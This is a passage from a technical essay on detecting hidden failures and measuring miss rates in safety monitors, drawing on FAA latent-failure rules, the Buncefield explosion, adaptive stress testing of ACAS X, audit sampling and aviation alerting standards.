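Airlines face the reverse problem of deciding how often to test. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a report for the US Department of Defense, Nowlan and Heap of United Airlines dealt separately with hidden functions, whose loss the crew would not notice in normal work. They called the tests for them failure-finding tasks. In this method, the wanted availability A, which is the share of time that the function should be working, determines the interval. Setting 1 − A equal to λT/2 gives

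T = 2(1 − A)/λ.

At a rate of 2 hidden failures per million hours, 99% availability requires a test every 10,000 hours (about 14 months), and 99.9% availability requires one every 1,000 hours (about six weeks).

The required availability can be based on the accident rate people are prepared to accept. If a demand occurs once in 20 years and the limit is one accident in 10,000 years, the function may fail on one demand in 500. Its availability must then be 99.8%, and the test interval is 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks.

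With an imperfect test, there may be no test interval that achieves the goal. The monitor whose test finds 70% of faults is out of action for 3.9% of its 15-year life because of the faults the test misses alone, so it can't reach 99% availability. The operator would have to find a better test or replace the monitor early. Even with constant testing, reaching 99% would mean replacing it every 3.8 years.

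### The US rule on latent failures in airliners

In August 2024, the FAA published an amendment to 14 CFR 25.1309, its general regulation on the safety of aircraft systems, that limits hidden failures in airliners. The amendment took effect on 26 September. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the earlier rules did not prevent the agency from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure could combine with another failure to cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers scheduled inspections for such failures as industry practice, but the rules did not require them.

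The FAA now calls a latent failure significant if it would lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition when combined with at least one other specific failure or event. A catastrophic condition means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. In a car, a failed braking monitor would be the equivalent of a significant latent failure.

Manufacturers must eliminate each significant latent failure "as far as practical". If that isn't practical, they must minimise the time it can stay hidden (its latency). The requirement does not apply if the system would meet the rule's safety targets even with the latent failure present.

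The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the advisory circular that explains how to comply, says manufacturers should first try to add reliable monitoring that reveals the failure when it happens. Where they can't, they should choose tests run by the system at power-up or by pilots, such as before the first flight of the day, rather than maintenance at long intervals. Spanair's daily check of its take-off warning, for example, limited how long a failure could stay hidden. The circular calls periodic checks "undesirable" as a substitute for practical and reliable monitoring.

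For latent failures that remain, the circular accepts either of two limits. The manufacturer can show that the failure would not stay hidden for more than one flight, or that

failure rate × exposure time ≤ 1/1000.

At 2 failures per million hours, this allows an exposure time of 500 flight hours. An airliner that flies ten hours a day would need a test every 50 days. The limit applies just before a test, when the monitor is most likely to have failed, so the average probability that it has failed is at most 0.05%.

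The FAA first proposed putting the 1/1000 limit in the regulation itself. Garmin, an aircraft electronics maker, objected that the limit would apply even if a catastrophe required four or five failures at once. The FAA moved the limit to the circular, where it is one accepted way to comply.

Stricter conditions apply when two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show all of the following:

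- Adding further fault tolerance, such as another monitor or a backup, is impractical.
- If any one latent failure has already occurred, the remaining chance of catastrophe is "remote", which the circular puts at about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less.
- The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1/1000.

The general limit for catastrophes, about one in a billion per flight hour, still applies. The extra conditions stop manufacturers from meeting it by pairing a very reliable part with an unreliable one. Suppose the latent failure has a probability of one in a million and the active failure happens once in 1,000 hours. Their product is one in a billion. But passengers on an aircraft that already had the latent failure would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe every hour, which breaks the second condition. If the latent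 failure were present 10% of the time and the active failure happened once in 100 million hours, the product would be the same, but the design would break the third condition.

The FAA circular gives two combinations that pass. If the latent failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the active failure may occur about once in a million hours. If the active failure occurs once in 100,000 hours, the latent failure may have a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the latent failure occurs twice per million hours, the second combination would require a test every 50 flight hours. Where safety depends on such tests, the manufacturer must list them among the aircraft's mandatory maintenance tasks.

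### A test that can disable the protection: Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, was filling with petrol. *Buncefield*, the COMAH Competent Authority's official report on the causes, describes two protections against overfilling. Staff could watch a level gauge, and an independent switch high in the tank was meant to stop the filling automatically. The gauge stuck and the switch did not work. Petrol began to spill from the roof shortly before six the next morning. The vapour exploded, starting a fire that burned for five days. Courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

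The switch had a test lever. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011), the lever needed a padlock to stay in its working position, and the supplier had not communicated this. Technicians had to put the padlock back after every test so that the lever could not fall or stay in the wrong place (Elliott, *CAST Analysis Of The Buncefield Incident*, 2016). The padlock was missing, and the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) reports that nobody on the site really understood what it was for.

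Maintenance tests had indicated that the switch worked, while operating staff said it did not. Both could have been right, because a technician who moves the lever and gets the expected signal records a pass. If the lever then drops out of its working position, the protection is lost, but the next test won't reveal this because it begins by moving the lever again.

The accident required one latent failure and one active one, the combination that the aviation rule addresses. Because the switch did not work, a stuck gauge was enough to cause an overflow. The gauge had stuck repeatedly since August, so the second condition would have ruled out relying on it.

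If each test has a chance p of leaving the device dead until the next test, the average probability that the device is dead rises to about λT/2 + p. If p is 1%, this probability is 1.9% with yearly tests, instead of 0.9%. Monthly tests would reduce it to about 1.1%, but no test interval can bring it below 1%.

Testing also disables protection while it is under way. If each test takes the device out of service for h hours and the plant keeps running, the average becomes

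λT/2 + h/T,

which is lowest when T = √(2h/λ). For a two-hour test and 2 failures per million hours, the best interval is about 1,400 hours, or two months, and the device is unavailable 0.28% of the time. Weekly tests would make it unavailable 1.2% of the time, which is worse than testing it once a year. This cost disappears if the test takes place while nothing needs protection, as with a parked car.

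The FAA lets manufacturers exceed the 1/1000 limit if meeting it would require complex tests beside the runway, where mechanics are more likely to make mistakes. Manufacturers may leave these tests for a maintenance facility, although a failure can then stay hidden for longer.

A test procedure should therefore end with a check that the protection is back in service. Green and Bell recommend recording the equipment's condition as the technicians found it and as they left it. Software monitors need the same check, because an engineer can put one into test mode and forget to switch it back. The Midwest ISO analyst made a similar mistake in 2003 by forgetting to restart the automatic runs.

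### Which parts of a learned monitor fit the formula

The formula λT/2 applies to equipment that works at first and breaks at a random time. A learned monitor that can't recognise cyclists in the rain has had this fault since training. The fault does not become more likely over time, and a test does not reset its probability to zero. If nobody changes the network or the test images, a second test will give the same result as the first.

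A car's monitor that cannot detect cyclists in the rain may miss alerts at a steady rate. If the car meets a cyclist in the rain about every 500 hours, the monitor will miss an alert about every 500 hours. This rate depends on the roads and the weather and is the same just before a periodic test as just after it, so testing more often does not reduce it.

Aviation makes a similar distinction. Under the FAA circular, errors, such as mistakes in requirements or design, may cause failures but are not failures themselves. For complex systems, the circular relies on disciplined development to find errors, because nobody could test every state. It also says that manufacturers should consider, after any modification, whether the existing safety assessment still applies. This matters even for simple hardware. According to IChemE, the Buncefield depot had fitted a new type of switch without assessing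 the change.

Most new faults in a learned monitor appear after a change, such as a software update. Suppose a carmaker updates its software every month, and each update has a 2% chance of making the monitor miss some danger it used to detect. If the carmaker tests the monitor only once a year, the chance that the monitor has such a fault averages about 12% over the year. Testing each update before release would prevent the release of any fault that the test can find.

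Faults that the test misses accumulate with each update, as the undetectable hardware faults did with each year. If the test finds 70% of the harmful updates, 0.6% of all updates still introduce a hidden fault. After five years, or 60 updates, the chance that the monitor has at least one hidden fault is about 30%, assuming no later update repairs it. Repeating the same test won't find these faults, so engineers have to add new test cases.

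Several kinds of change should trigger a new test:

- A change to the monitor's own network, threshold or rules.
- A change to the software around it, such as a new image format.
- A different camera, or the same camera in a new position.
- A retrained controller, because the monitor's coverage can fall even if nobody has touched the monitor.
- Use in a new city, climate or type of traffic.

Electric scooters may become common in a city over a year without any software release to prompt a test. Calendar tests therefore remain useful for learned monitors, but they need recent recordings. Images from before the scooters arrived would give the same passing result every year, even if the monitor failed on scooters.

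The two kinds of fault also require tests in different places. A loose connector affects one car, so a mechanic has to test every car. If a network cannot recognise cyclists, every car with the same software and sensors has the same fault, so engineers can look for it on a single copy in a laboratory. This is cheaper than testing every car, but if the engineers miss the fault, it remains in the whole fleet.

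| Part of the monitor | Typical hidden fault | Does λT/2 apply? | When to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors, relays, power supply | Random break | Yes | At regular intervals, in every car |
| Memory that stores the network | Random change to a stored number | Yes | At regular intervals, in every car |
| Brakes and other parts that wear | Failure that becomes more likely with age | Only before wear sets in | More often as the part ages |
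| Ordinary software and written rules | Mistake made in development | No | After every change, on one copy |
| Learned score and its threshold | Danger that the monitor never learned to detect | No | After every change, and regularly on recent recordings |

The formula works poorly for dirt on a sensor because the dirt depends on the weather. The radar is most likely to be covered in winter, and a yearly average doesn't show this.

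If hardware failures and misses are unrelated, the formula still gives q in q + (1 − q)m, the share of demands on which a monitor with miss rate m fails. With a q of 0.9% and an m of 10%, the monitor fails on 10.8% of demands. Testing the hardware monthly instead of yearly would lower this only to 10.1%, while halving the miss rate would lower it to 5.8%. For a monitor that misses 0.1% of demands, the total is about 1%, and monthly hardware tests would cut it to less than 0.2%.

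## Measuring how often the alert fails to come

The miss rate m in these calculations is the number of missed alerts divided by the number of demands. It has to be measured, and it can't be calculated from the monitor's own records. An alert log lists correct alerts and false alarms but not missed alerts, so it shows neither the number of misses nor the total number of demands.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) shows how misleading an alert log can be. It describes a monitor that alerts when an AI agent keeps returning to the same few states, and tests it on recorded runs. With a strict threshold, every alert was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of the failures. A looser threshold caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alerts were correct. An operator with only the two alert logs would probably prefer the strict threshold, even though it missed almost nine failures in ten. The researchers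 could calculate the miss rate because they knew how each recorded run had ended.

Engineers can obtain known demands by injecting faults or staging dangers, replaying recorded runs, searching a simulator for dangers that raise no alert, or checking a random sample of periods when the monitor was silent. Laboratory tests usually start with a working monitor, so they measure m. Checking real silent periods also counts the dangers that occur while the monitor is dead.

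### Injected faults and staged dangers

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose and recording what happens. Engineers might freeze the radar's readings or add 10 metres to every distance. To stage a danger, they leave the equipment intact and put a foam obstacle in the road. In both cases they know when the fault or danger began, so they can measure late alerts as well as missing ones. Cao and colleagues, for example, added random noise to one of the two variables in their simulated oscillator from step 100 onward, so they could count any delay from that step.

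An injected fault doesn't always create a demand. In the same researchers' robot test, the arm left its workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the monitor and in 19 of 180 with it. The arm therefore stayed inside in 161 runs (89%) with the monitor, but it would have stayed inside in 97 of the 180 runs anyway. If the stop itself never pushed the arm out, it prevented 64 of 83 exits, a coverage of 77%.

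When engineers stage dangers, they also decide how common each type is. The overall miss rate depends on this mix, as it did with fog and clear weather in the earlier example. Engineers who don't know the real proportions should report a separate rate for each type, such as lorries and cyclists.

### Replaying the same moment with and without the monitor

A recorded crash is a known demand, so engineers can feed its sensor data to the monitor and check whether it alerts in time. But they can't tell from the recording whether braking would have prevented the crash, because the images continue as if the car had never slowed down. In a simulator, the images change when the car brakes, so Terrosi and colleagues tested this by replaying each simulated crash with the monitor able to apply the brakes.

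Running a scenario once with a monitor and once without it doesn't show whether the monitor made a difference, because the two runs may differ by chance. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) compared repeated runs of AI coding agents on the same tasks with the same settings. For each of three systems, it examined 1,110 pairs of runs, and in 13% to 14% of pairs one run passed the final check and the other did not.

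Replay avoids this by restoring the exact state before the alert. *ReplayRCA* (2026) repeats an agent's recorded actions and checks that every observation matches the original byte for byte. It then replaces one action and lets the agent continue. For comparison, it restores the same state again, repeats the original action and lets the agent continue. This paired placebo shows how often the run would have succeeded without the change.

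Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) used replay in *RESCUE* to evaluate monitors for two vision-language-action models that control a simulated robot arm. In runs of up to 220 steps, they saved the complete state of the simulator and the model every eight or ten steps. They then restarted the robot from these states several times with small random disturbances. The model either continued as before or first carried out a fixed recovery manoeuvre, in which the arm paused, put down what it was holding and drew back. The researchers called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

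The researchers also checked the replay. In 3,000 restarts, the arm's joints moved exactly as in the original run. But another test, without random disturbances, showed that in runs with simulated sensor noise, the restarted robot did not receive the same observations as the original. The researchers corrected this and repeated the affected runs. Without that test, they might have attributed differences in the outcome to the recovery manoeuvre when the images had caused them.

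One of the two models failed in 66 runs on the harder set of tasks. Only 14 of these runs included a recoverable state if the model could do nothing but continue, and 34 did if it could also use the manoeuvre. In the other 32, neither response was likely to succeed, whenever the alert came. Engineers who count all 66 failures as demands measure the monitor and the fallback together. To measure the monitor's timing, they would need to count only the 34 in which a timely alert could have helped.

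With the manoeuvre available, the last recoverable state typically came around step 64. One monitor, which alerts when the robot's hand has hardly moved for some time, raised an alert in 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133. Counting only missing alerts would give it a miss rate of 12%, although many of its alerts came too late to save the run. When the model simply continued, an alert at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures, so late alerts don't necessarily mean that the detection method is poor. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a monitor's timing with that of random alerts.

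A monitor that alerts constantly misses no failures, so the replays must also include successful runs to measure false alarms. In this study, an alert could stop a run and start it again from the beginning. This saves time if the run was going to fail, but a false alarm adds a reset and another attempt. The researchers assumed that a typical successful run takes a tenth as much time as a reset. In 1,000 runs, about 137 would fail, and the monitor would stop about 121 of those early, saving as much time as 11 resets take. Each false alarm wastes as much time as about 1.24 resets, so the monitor would save time overall only if it raised no more than nine in the 863 successful runs, or 1%. Its actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. The acceptable rate would be different if a failure meant a collision rather than lost time.

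### Searching for dangers that raise no alert

A good monitor may miss so few dangers that random simulations never produce an example. Adaptive stress testing instead uses a program that learns which disturbances lead to failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb, descend or level off, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The search has six steps:

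1. Engineers build a simulator of the system and its surroundings, including the probability of each disturbance. In the ACAS X study, the disturbances were the pilots' own turns, climbs and descents, with probabilities based on radar records of US air traffic.
2. They define the event to search for. Here it was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.
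3. At each moment of a simulated flight, the search program chooses a disturbance.
4. The simulator calculates what happens next and reports how likely the disturbance was, whether the event has occurred and how close the aircraft have come.
5. The program receives a reward based on these reports. It then starts the flight again and more often chooses the disturbances that earned high rewards.
6. After a set number of flights, it returns the one with the highest total reward.

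The reward has three parts. Each step adds log p(x | s), where x is the disturbance and s is the current state. This value is lower for less likely disturbances. A flight that ends in the event earns a fixed bonus. A flight that ends without it loses d points, where d is the closest distance between the aircraft, so near misses score higher than harmless flights. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the program looks for the most likely way to reach the event. For example, two disturbances with a probability of 10% each (1% combined) score higher than a single disturbance with a probability of 0.1%.

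The program also has to try new disturbances occasionally, because its early favourites may not be the best. When it returns to a state it has visited before, it chooses the disturbance with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, x)).

Q is the average total reward that followed disturbance x in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to that state, and N(s, x) is the number of times the program tried x there. The second term is large for disturbances that the program has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the weight of that term. The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so the program chose the starting numbers, or seeds, of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduced the same flight, so the engineers could replay any failure.

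Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, running 2,000 simulated flights for each, and found a near collision in 18. In a comparison with equal computing time, plain random simulation found none. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot needed to respond, so the instruction to climb moved one aircraft towards the other. A search of 100 encounters between three aircraft found 25 near collisions. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so none got out of the others' way. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

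In most of these cases, ACAS X gave instructions that came too late or did not help, so the failures were not silent. To search for silent failures, engineers would have to change the event in the second step. For the braking monitor, the event could be a crash that full braking would have prevented, but where no alert came in time to brake.

A variant of the method could help find such cases. It runs two simulators with the same seeds and rewards the program when one system fails but the other does not. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with the older TCAS. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten highest-scoring flights from each. ACAS X had a near collision in 28 of these 27,000 flights. When they reversed the roles, TCAS had 39. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it alerted later than TCAS would have, which is a disadvantage of designing it to give fewer unnecessary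 alerts. In another, TCAS gave no instruction and the aircraft passed safely, while the instructions from ACAS X led to a near collision.

Engineers could adapt this to the braking monitor by giving one simulated car the real monitor and the other an ideal one that knows the true distance to every obstacle. If only the first car crashes, a timely alert would have prevented the crash. They could also compare a learned monitor before and after retraining to find dangers that only the new version misses.

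Published searches for failures in learned systems have mostly tested controllers rather than monitors. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) looked for the most likely series of image disturbances that would make a neural network fail while steering an aircraft on the ground. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) started from near misses in simulated drives and varied the conditions around them. They found 38% more failures in less time than with an existing failure predictor. Near misses without an alert would be a natural starting point for testing a monitor.

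A search on a camera-based monitor needs a realistic model of how likely each image is. Otherwise the search may find changes to individual pixels that fool the monitor but that no camera would produce.

### Why a search does not give a miss rate

In 18 of the 100 encounters, the program found at least one near collision among the 2,000 flights it tried, which doesn't mean that ACAS X fails in 18% of encounters. When engineers simulated about six million random encounters from a similar traffic model with a later version of ACAS X, the near-collision rate was about one in 5,700. Random simulations also give very different rates if they draw on different encounters. The same version had a near collision in about one in 53 encounters from another collection.

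The same caution applies to *SafePlanner* (2026), which reports 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 test cases (2.5%) for Baidu's Apollo driving software. The test program was designed to generate critical situations, so this rate is a poor guide to how often hazardous behaviour occurs on the road. The tests also covered only about 63% of the software's decision branches, so they can't show that the rest are safe.

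Engineers can calculate a rate from an unrepresentative test by reweighting the results. If q(x) is the probability of situation x in the test and p(x) its probability in operation, they give each miss a weight of p(x)/q(x):

miss rate ≈ (sum of the weights of all misses) / n,

where n is the number of demands in the test. Suppose engineers simulate 500 demands in fog and 500 in clear weather, and the monitor misses 50 in fog and 5 in clear weather. The raw miss rate is 5.5%. If only 10% of real demands occur in fog, each foggy miss gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each clear one a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The estimate is then (50 × 0.2 + 5 × 1.8)/1,000, or 1.9%.

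This works if the engineers know both probabilities and the test includes every type of situation that occurs in operation. Adaptive stress testing usually meets neither condition. The program changes its choices after each flight, so it is hard to calculate how likely it was to try a particular flight, and it may ignore whole groups of situations. The probability figure that Lee and colleagues give for each near collision can't replace the weights. They can use it to compare individual flights, but the total risk also includes countless similar flights.

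A search that finds nothing doesn't show that the miss rate is low either. Lee and colleagues say that in the other 82 encounters, a near collision may have been impossible or the program may have failed to find one.

### How many demands a claim needs

If a test does use independent demands that represent real operation, the statistics are simple. A monitor with miss rate m gives n correct alerts in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. To claim a certain miss rate with 95% confidence, engineers need enough demands that a monitor with exactly that rate would have no more than a 5% chance of passing without a miss. For small m, this gives

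m ≤ about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. To show a miss rate of 1% or less, the monitor has to alert on 299 demands in a row. In the earlier example, the braking monitor faces one demand every 100 driving hours, so collecting 299 real demands would take about 30,000 hours.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Demands needed with no miss | Demands needed with one miss |
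|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of 10% or less | 29 | 46 |
| Miss rate of 1% or less | 299 | 473 |
| Miss rate of 0.1% or less | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Engineers have to choose between the two plans before they start. If they plan for 299 demands and extend the test to 473 only after a miss, a monitor with a 1% miss rate has two chances to pass and would do so 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If they repair the monitor after a miss, they have to restart the count because they are testing a new monitor.

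The monitor's true miss rate also has to be well below the claimed rate for it to be likely to pass. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 demands without a miss, and one with a true miss rate of 0.1% would still fail about a quarter of the time.

When a test does produce misses, engineers can calculate a range of miss rates compatible with the result. Yang and Wang observed two misses in 31 demands, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 21%. If the true rate were below the lower end, the chance of two or more misses would be less than 2.5%, and the same is true of two or fewer misses if the rate were above the upper end. Two-sided intervals like this give a slightly higher upper limit than the 3/n rule because they allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end. For zero events in 100 trials, the limit is 3.6%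 instead of 3%.

### Checking a random sample of silence

Engineers can also look for misses in actual use by checking a sample of the periods when the monitor was silent. Suppose a fleet of cars records 10,000 episodes, each a few minutes long. The monitor raises an alert in 100 of them, and reviewers find that 80 of those alerts were correct. The reviewers then check 500 of the 9,900 silent episodes, chosen at random, and find one in which the monitor should have raised an alert.

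| | Danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Silent, checked | 1 | 499 | 500 |
| Silent, not checked | Unknown | Unknown | 9,400 |

Finding one danger in a sample of 500 silent episodes suggests that all 9,900 contain about 20. Adding the 80 dangers that the monitor detected gives about 100 demands. If the fallback prevented harm after every correct alert, coverage is about 80%.

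A single finding is weak evidence, though. The 95% confidence interval for one danger in 500 episodes runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%. At the upper end, the silent episodes would include about 110 misses, and coverage would be only 42%. At the lower end, the danger the reviewers found would be the only miss, and coverage would be 99%. Even if they had found none, the upper limit from the 3/n rule would be 59 misses, so they could claim only that coverage was at least about 58%.

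A larger audit narrows the interval. With ten times as many episodes of each kind, and ten dangers in 5,000 silent episodes, the estimate would still be 80%, but the interval would run from about 69% to 89%.

Coverage calculated from the checked episodes alone is too high, because the reviewers checked every alert but only about one in 20 silent episodes. The checked episodes contain 81 dangers, of which the monitor detected 80, which gives a coverage of 99%. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors often order a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, mainly after a positive screening test. Most of the sick patients with a negative test then never appear in the data, so the test seems to detect a larger share of disease than it does.

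Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this problem in 1983. It uses the share of sick people among the verified patients with each test result, and applies that share to all patients with the same result. For the monitor, the formula is

coverage = P(alert) × P(danger | alert) / [P(alert) × P(danger | alert) + P(silence) × P(danger | silence)].

With the figures above, this is 0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.002), or about 80%. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the decision to verify doesn't depend on whether they are sick. Choosing silent episodes to check at random ensures this. If engineers instead check the ones that passengers complained about, they will find more dangers but can't tell how many remain in the episodes they didn't check.

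If cars save video only after an alert or hard braking, reviewers will have no footage of ordinary silent periods to check, so designers need to have the cars save some periods at random too.

Engineers can check suspicious episodes more often if they adjust the estimate to account for it. Suppose 900 of the 9,900 silent episodes contained a near-alert, and reviewers check 400 of these and 100 of the other 9,000. Each missed danger they find then counts as 2.25 misses if it was among the near-alerts and 90 if it was among the others, because each checked episode represents that many. Concentrating on near-alerts works well if the monitor usually comes close to alerting when it misses a danger, but badly for confident mistakes, such as labelling a pedestrian as a statue, because reviewers would check few of those episodes.

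### Errors that a larger sample does not remove

More demands or more audited episodes reduce the effect of chance, but not errors in how the engineers obtained or labelled them.

A staged fault may be easier to detect than a real one. If engineers test the radar by unplugging it, the signal disappears at once and a self-check finds the fault. Mud, however, may weaken the echo gradually. A monitor could pass 299 tests with an unplugged radar and still miss most lorries through mud. Yang and Wang try to make staged faults more realistic by simulating sensors that lose data, reach their maximum reading, or always read too high or too low, but real sensors can fail in other ways.

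The 3/n rule also requires independent demands. Suppose engineers vary each of ten street scenes 30 times, for example by changing the colour of a parked car. That makes 300 demands, but if the monitor either handles all variations of a scene or none, the test contains only ten independent ones. Without a miss, it shows a miss rate below about 26%, not 1%. If the variations of a scene are related but not identical, a common approximation for the number of independent demands is

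n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of variations per scene and ρ is the correlation between their results. With k = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 demands are worth about 19. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had the same difficulty because their hundreds of tasks were variations of ten basic ones. For one monitor, they first estimated that acting on its alerts added between 0.03 and 0.14 resets to the cost of each completed task. When they treated variations of the same basic task as related, the upper limit doubled to 0.28.

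Errors in a simulator can create misses that would not happen in reality or hide ones that would. In the ACAS X study, the sensors had no noise and pilots always obeyed an instruction after a fixed delay. The simulator also left out the earlier warnings that make pilots aware of nearby aircraft, so sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are probably even rarer than it predicted. A search program is especially sensitive to such errors because it looks for anything that produces a failure, including unrealistic simulator behaviour. Engineers should therefore try to reproduce a sample of the results with real equipment, including some in which the monitor alerted correctly. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that real robots add delays, damage and contact forces that their simulations did not include. In all 262 failures in their study, the run exceeded the time limit, so the results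 provide little evidence about collisions.

The labels have to come from a source other than the monitor, such as video or a laser scanner. If reviewers use the monitor's own radar data to decide whether there was a lorry, they will overlook the same lorries the monitor missed and record no misses. They also can't judge an alert by whether a crash followed. As *Physical AI* (2026) points out, an alert isn't false merely because the response prevented the failure. Otherwise, better brakes would lead engineers to count more correct alerts as false alarms.

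Even independent reviewers make mistakes, and these matter most when dangers are rare. If they overlook half of the dangers in silent episodes, the one they found in the audit suggests 40 misses instead of 20, and estimated coverage falls from 80% to 67%. If they mistakenly see a danger in one of every 500 harmless episodes, the single finding may not be a miss. A second reviewer should therefore check every danger the first reports and a sample of the episodes the first considered harmless.

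Finally, the result applies only to the controller that was driving when the engineers collected the demands, because retraining the controller can lower the monitor's coverage, as it did in the simulation by Terrosi and colleagues. Engineers can rerun the old demands through the monitor to check that it still detects them, but they need demands created by the new controller to estimate the monitor's miss rate with that controller.

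## How aviation verifies warning systems, and what carries over to learned components

Aviation regulators approve warning systems on the basis of limits for failure rates, disciplined development and a small number of tests. They can't wait for hundreds of real situations that call for a warning, because these can be very rare. The terrain warning, for example, alerts pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground, as the crew of Korean Air flight 801 did at Guam, but an airliner may never come dangerously close to a mountain in its service life.

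Before 1975, the world's commercial jets had about eight such accidents a year, according to the FAA's *AC 25-23* (2000), a circular on installing terrain warnings. The first warning systems of the mid-1970s greatly reduced that number. The newer type, the terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), also compares the aircraft's position with a stored map, so it can alert pilots to a mountain ahead.

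### From an unsafe condition to an alert

The US regulation 14 CFR 25.1309(c) requires manufacturers to inform the crew of unsafe conditions in the aircraft's systems early enough for the crew to act. Under the FAA's circular on system design, a condition is unsafe if it would contribute significantly to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome unless the crew noticed it and responded properly. The information doesn't have to be an alert, since a wing close to stalling may shake the aircraft hard enough to warn the pilots without one.

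Terrain is a danger outside the aircraft, so separate operating rules require TAWS. The circular's reasoning still applies to the TAWS itself, because pilots who don't know it has failed may keep relying on it.

A companion regulation, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), sorts alerts by urgency:

| Level | When the crew must know | When the crew must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
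| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | No fixed urgency | Possibly afterwards | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach at least two of the crew's senses. Tesla removed the sound from its "FSD Degraded" warning, but an aircraft manufacturer could remove the sound from a caution only by replacing it with something else, such as a vibration. For terrain alerts, the FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) recommends a unique voice message or tone and a distinctive visual alert in each pilot's main field of view. A general alarm would delay the pilots, because they would have to look elsewhere to find out what was wrong.

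The rules also cover alerts that are silenced on purpose. A cockpit should give only one of these spoken alerts at a time. The FAA recommends giving a terrain warning before a traffic alert, so the traffic alert may stay silent while the terrain warning sounds. Manufacturers should document analyses and tests showing that such delays don't reduce safety.

If pilots inhibit an alert by hand, the FAA wants a clear indication to stay visible until the inhibition ends. It also wants the switch to be hard to operate by accident or habit, and it does not accept pulling a circuit breaker as the primary way to silence a false alert. At Guam, by contrast, the pilots had no indication that the ground-based warning covered only a ring far from the runway.

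### Numerical limits for failures but not for misses

The FAA limits how often a failure may occur based on its severity. A major failure, which significantly reduces safety margins, may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous failure about once in 10 million, and a catastrophic failure about once in a billion.

A monitor's allowed failure probability depends on what happens if it fails together with the system it watches. If a system failure without an alert would be catastrophic, the probability of both failing must be no more than one in a billion. Losing an alert also counts as a failure by itself, and the FAA treats it as major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

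The FAA's equipment standard for terrain warnings, *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* (2017), distinguishes between silent and announced failures. For the two more capable classes of equipment, losing the warning is a major failure if nothing indicates the loss but only a minor one if something does, even though the equipment may be equally unable to warn in both cases.

The FAA's installation circular gives limits for the complete system in the aircraft:

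| Failure | Maximum rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Loss of all functions | 1 in 1,000 |
| No alert when one is due, because of a hidden fault | 1 in 10,000 |
| False caution or warning because of a hidden fault | 1 in 10,000 |
| Misleading terrain display because of a hidden fault | 1 in 10,000 |

If a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) develops hidden failures at a rate of one per 10,000 hours and goes untested for 1,000 flight hours, the chance that it has failed averages about 5% over that period. Testing it every ten flight hours lowers the average to 0.05%, provided the test finds all such failures. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's specification *CS ACNS.E.TAWS.010 Required Functions and Interfaces* requires a self-test that the crew can start on the ground and, where feasible, in the air. It also requires the equipment to detect and announce failures of the TAWS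 and its sensors.

None of these limits covers a TAWS that works as designed but fails to detect a mountain. The FAA handles such misses separately. If the safety of a design depends on the crew responding to an indication, engineers must verify that the sensors and logic will "always detect" the situation, whatever its cause and in every phase of flight. They may assume in this check that the indication itself works.

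In terms of the earlier calculations, the regulator sets a numerical limit for q, the chance that the monitor is dead. The target for m, the miss rate of a working monitor, is zero in every situation the requirements cover.

Aviation divides unwanted alerts into false alerts, which result from a fault in the alerting system, and nuisance alerts, which occur when the system works as designed but no alert is needed. The limit of one in 10,000 hours applies only to false alerts. The rules require manufacturers to prevent nuisance alerts but set no maximum rate for them.

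The analysis doesn't assign a probability to the crew's response either, because the FAA considers it infeasible to estimate how likely crew errors are. If pilots can recognise an indication and the required action doesn't overload them, the analysis may assume that they will succeed. This assumption can be optimistic, because crews who get false or nuisance alerts may ignore a real one, according to the FAA's own guidance on alerts.

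### Building and testing the warning

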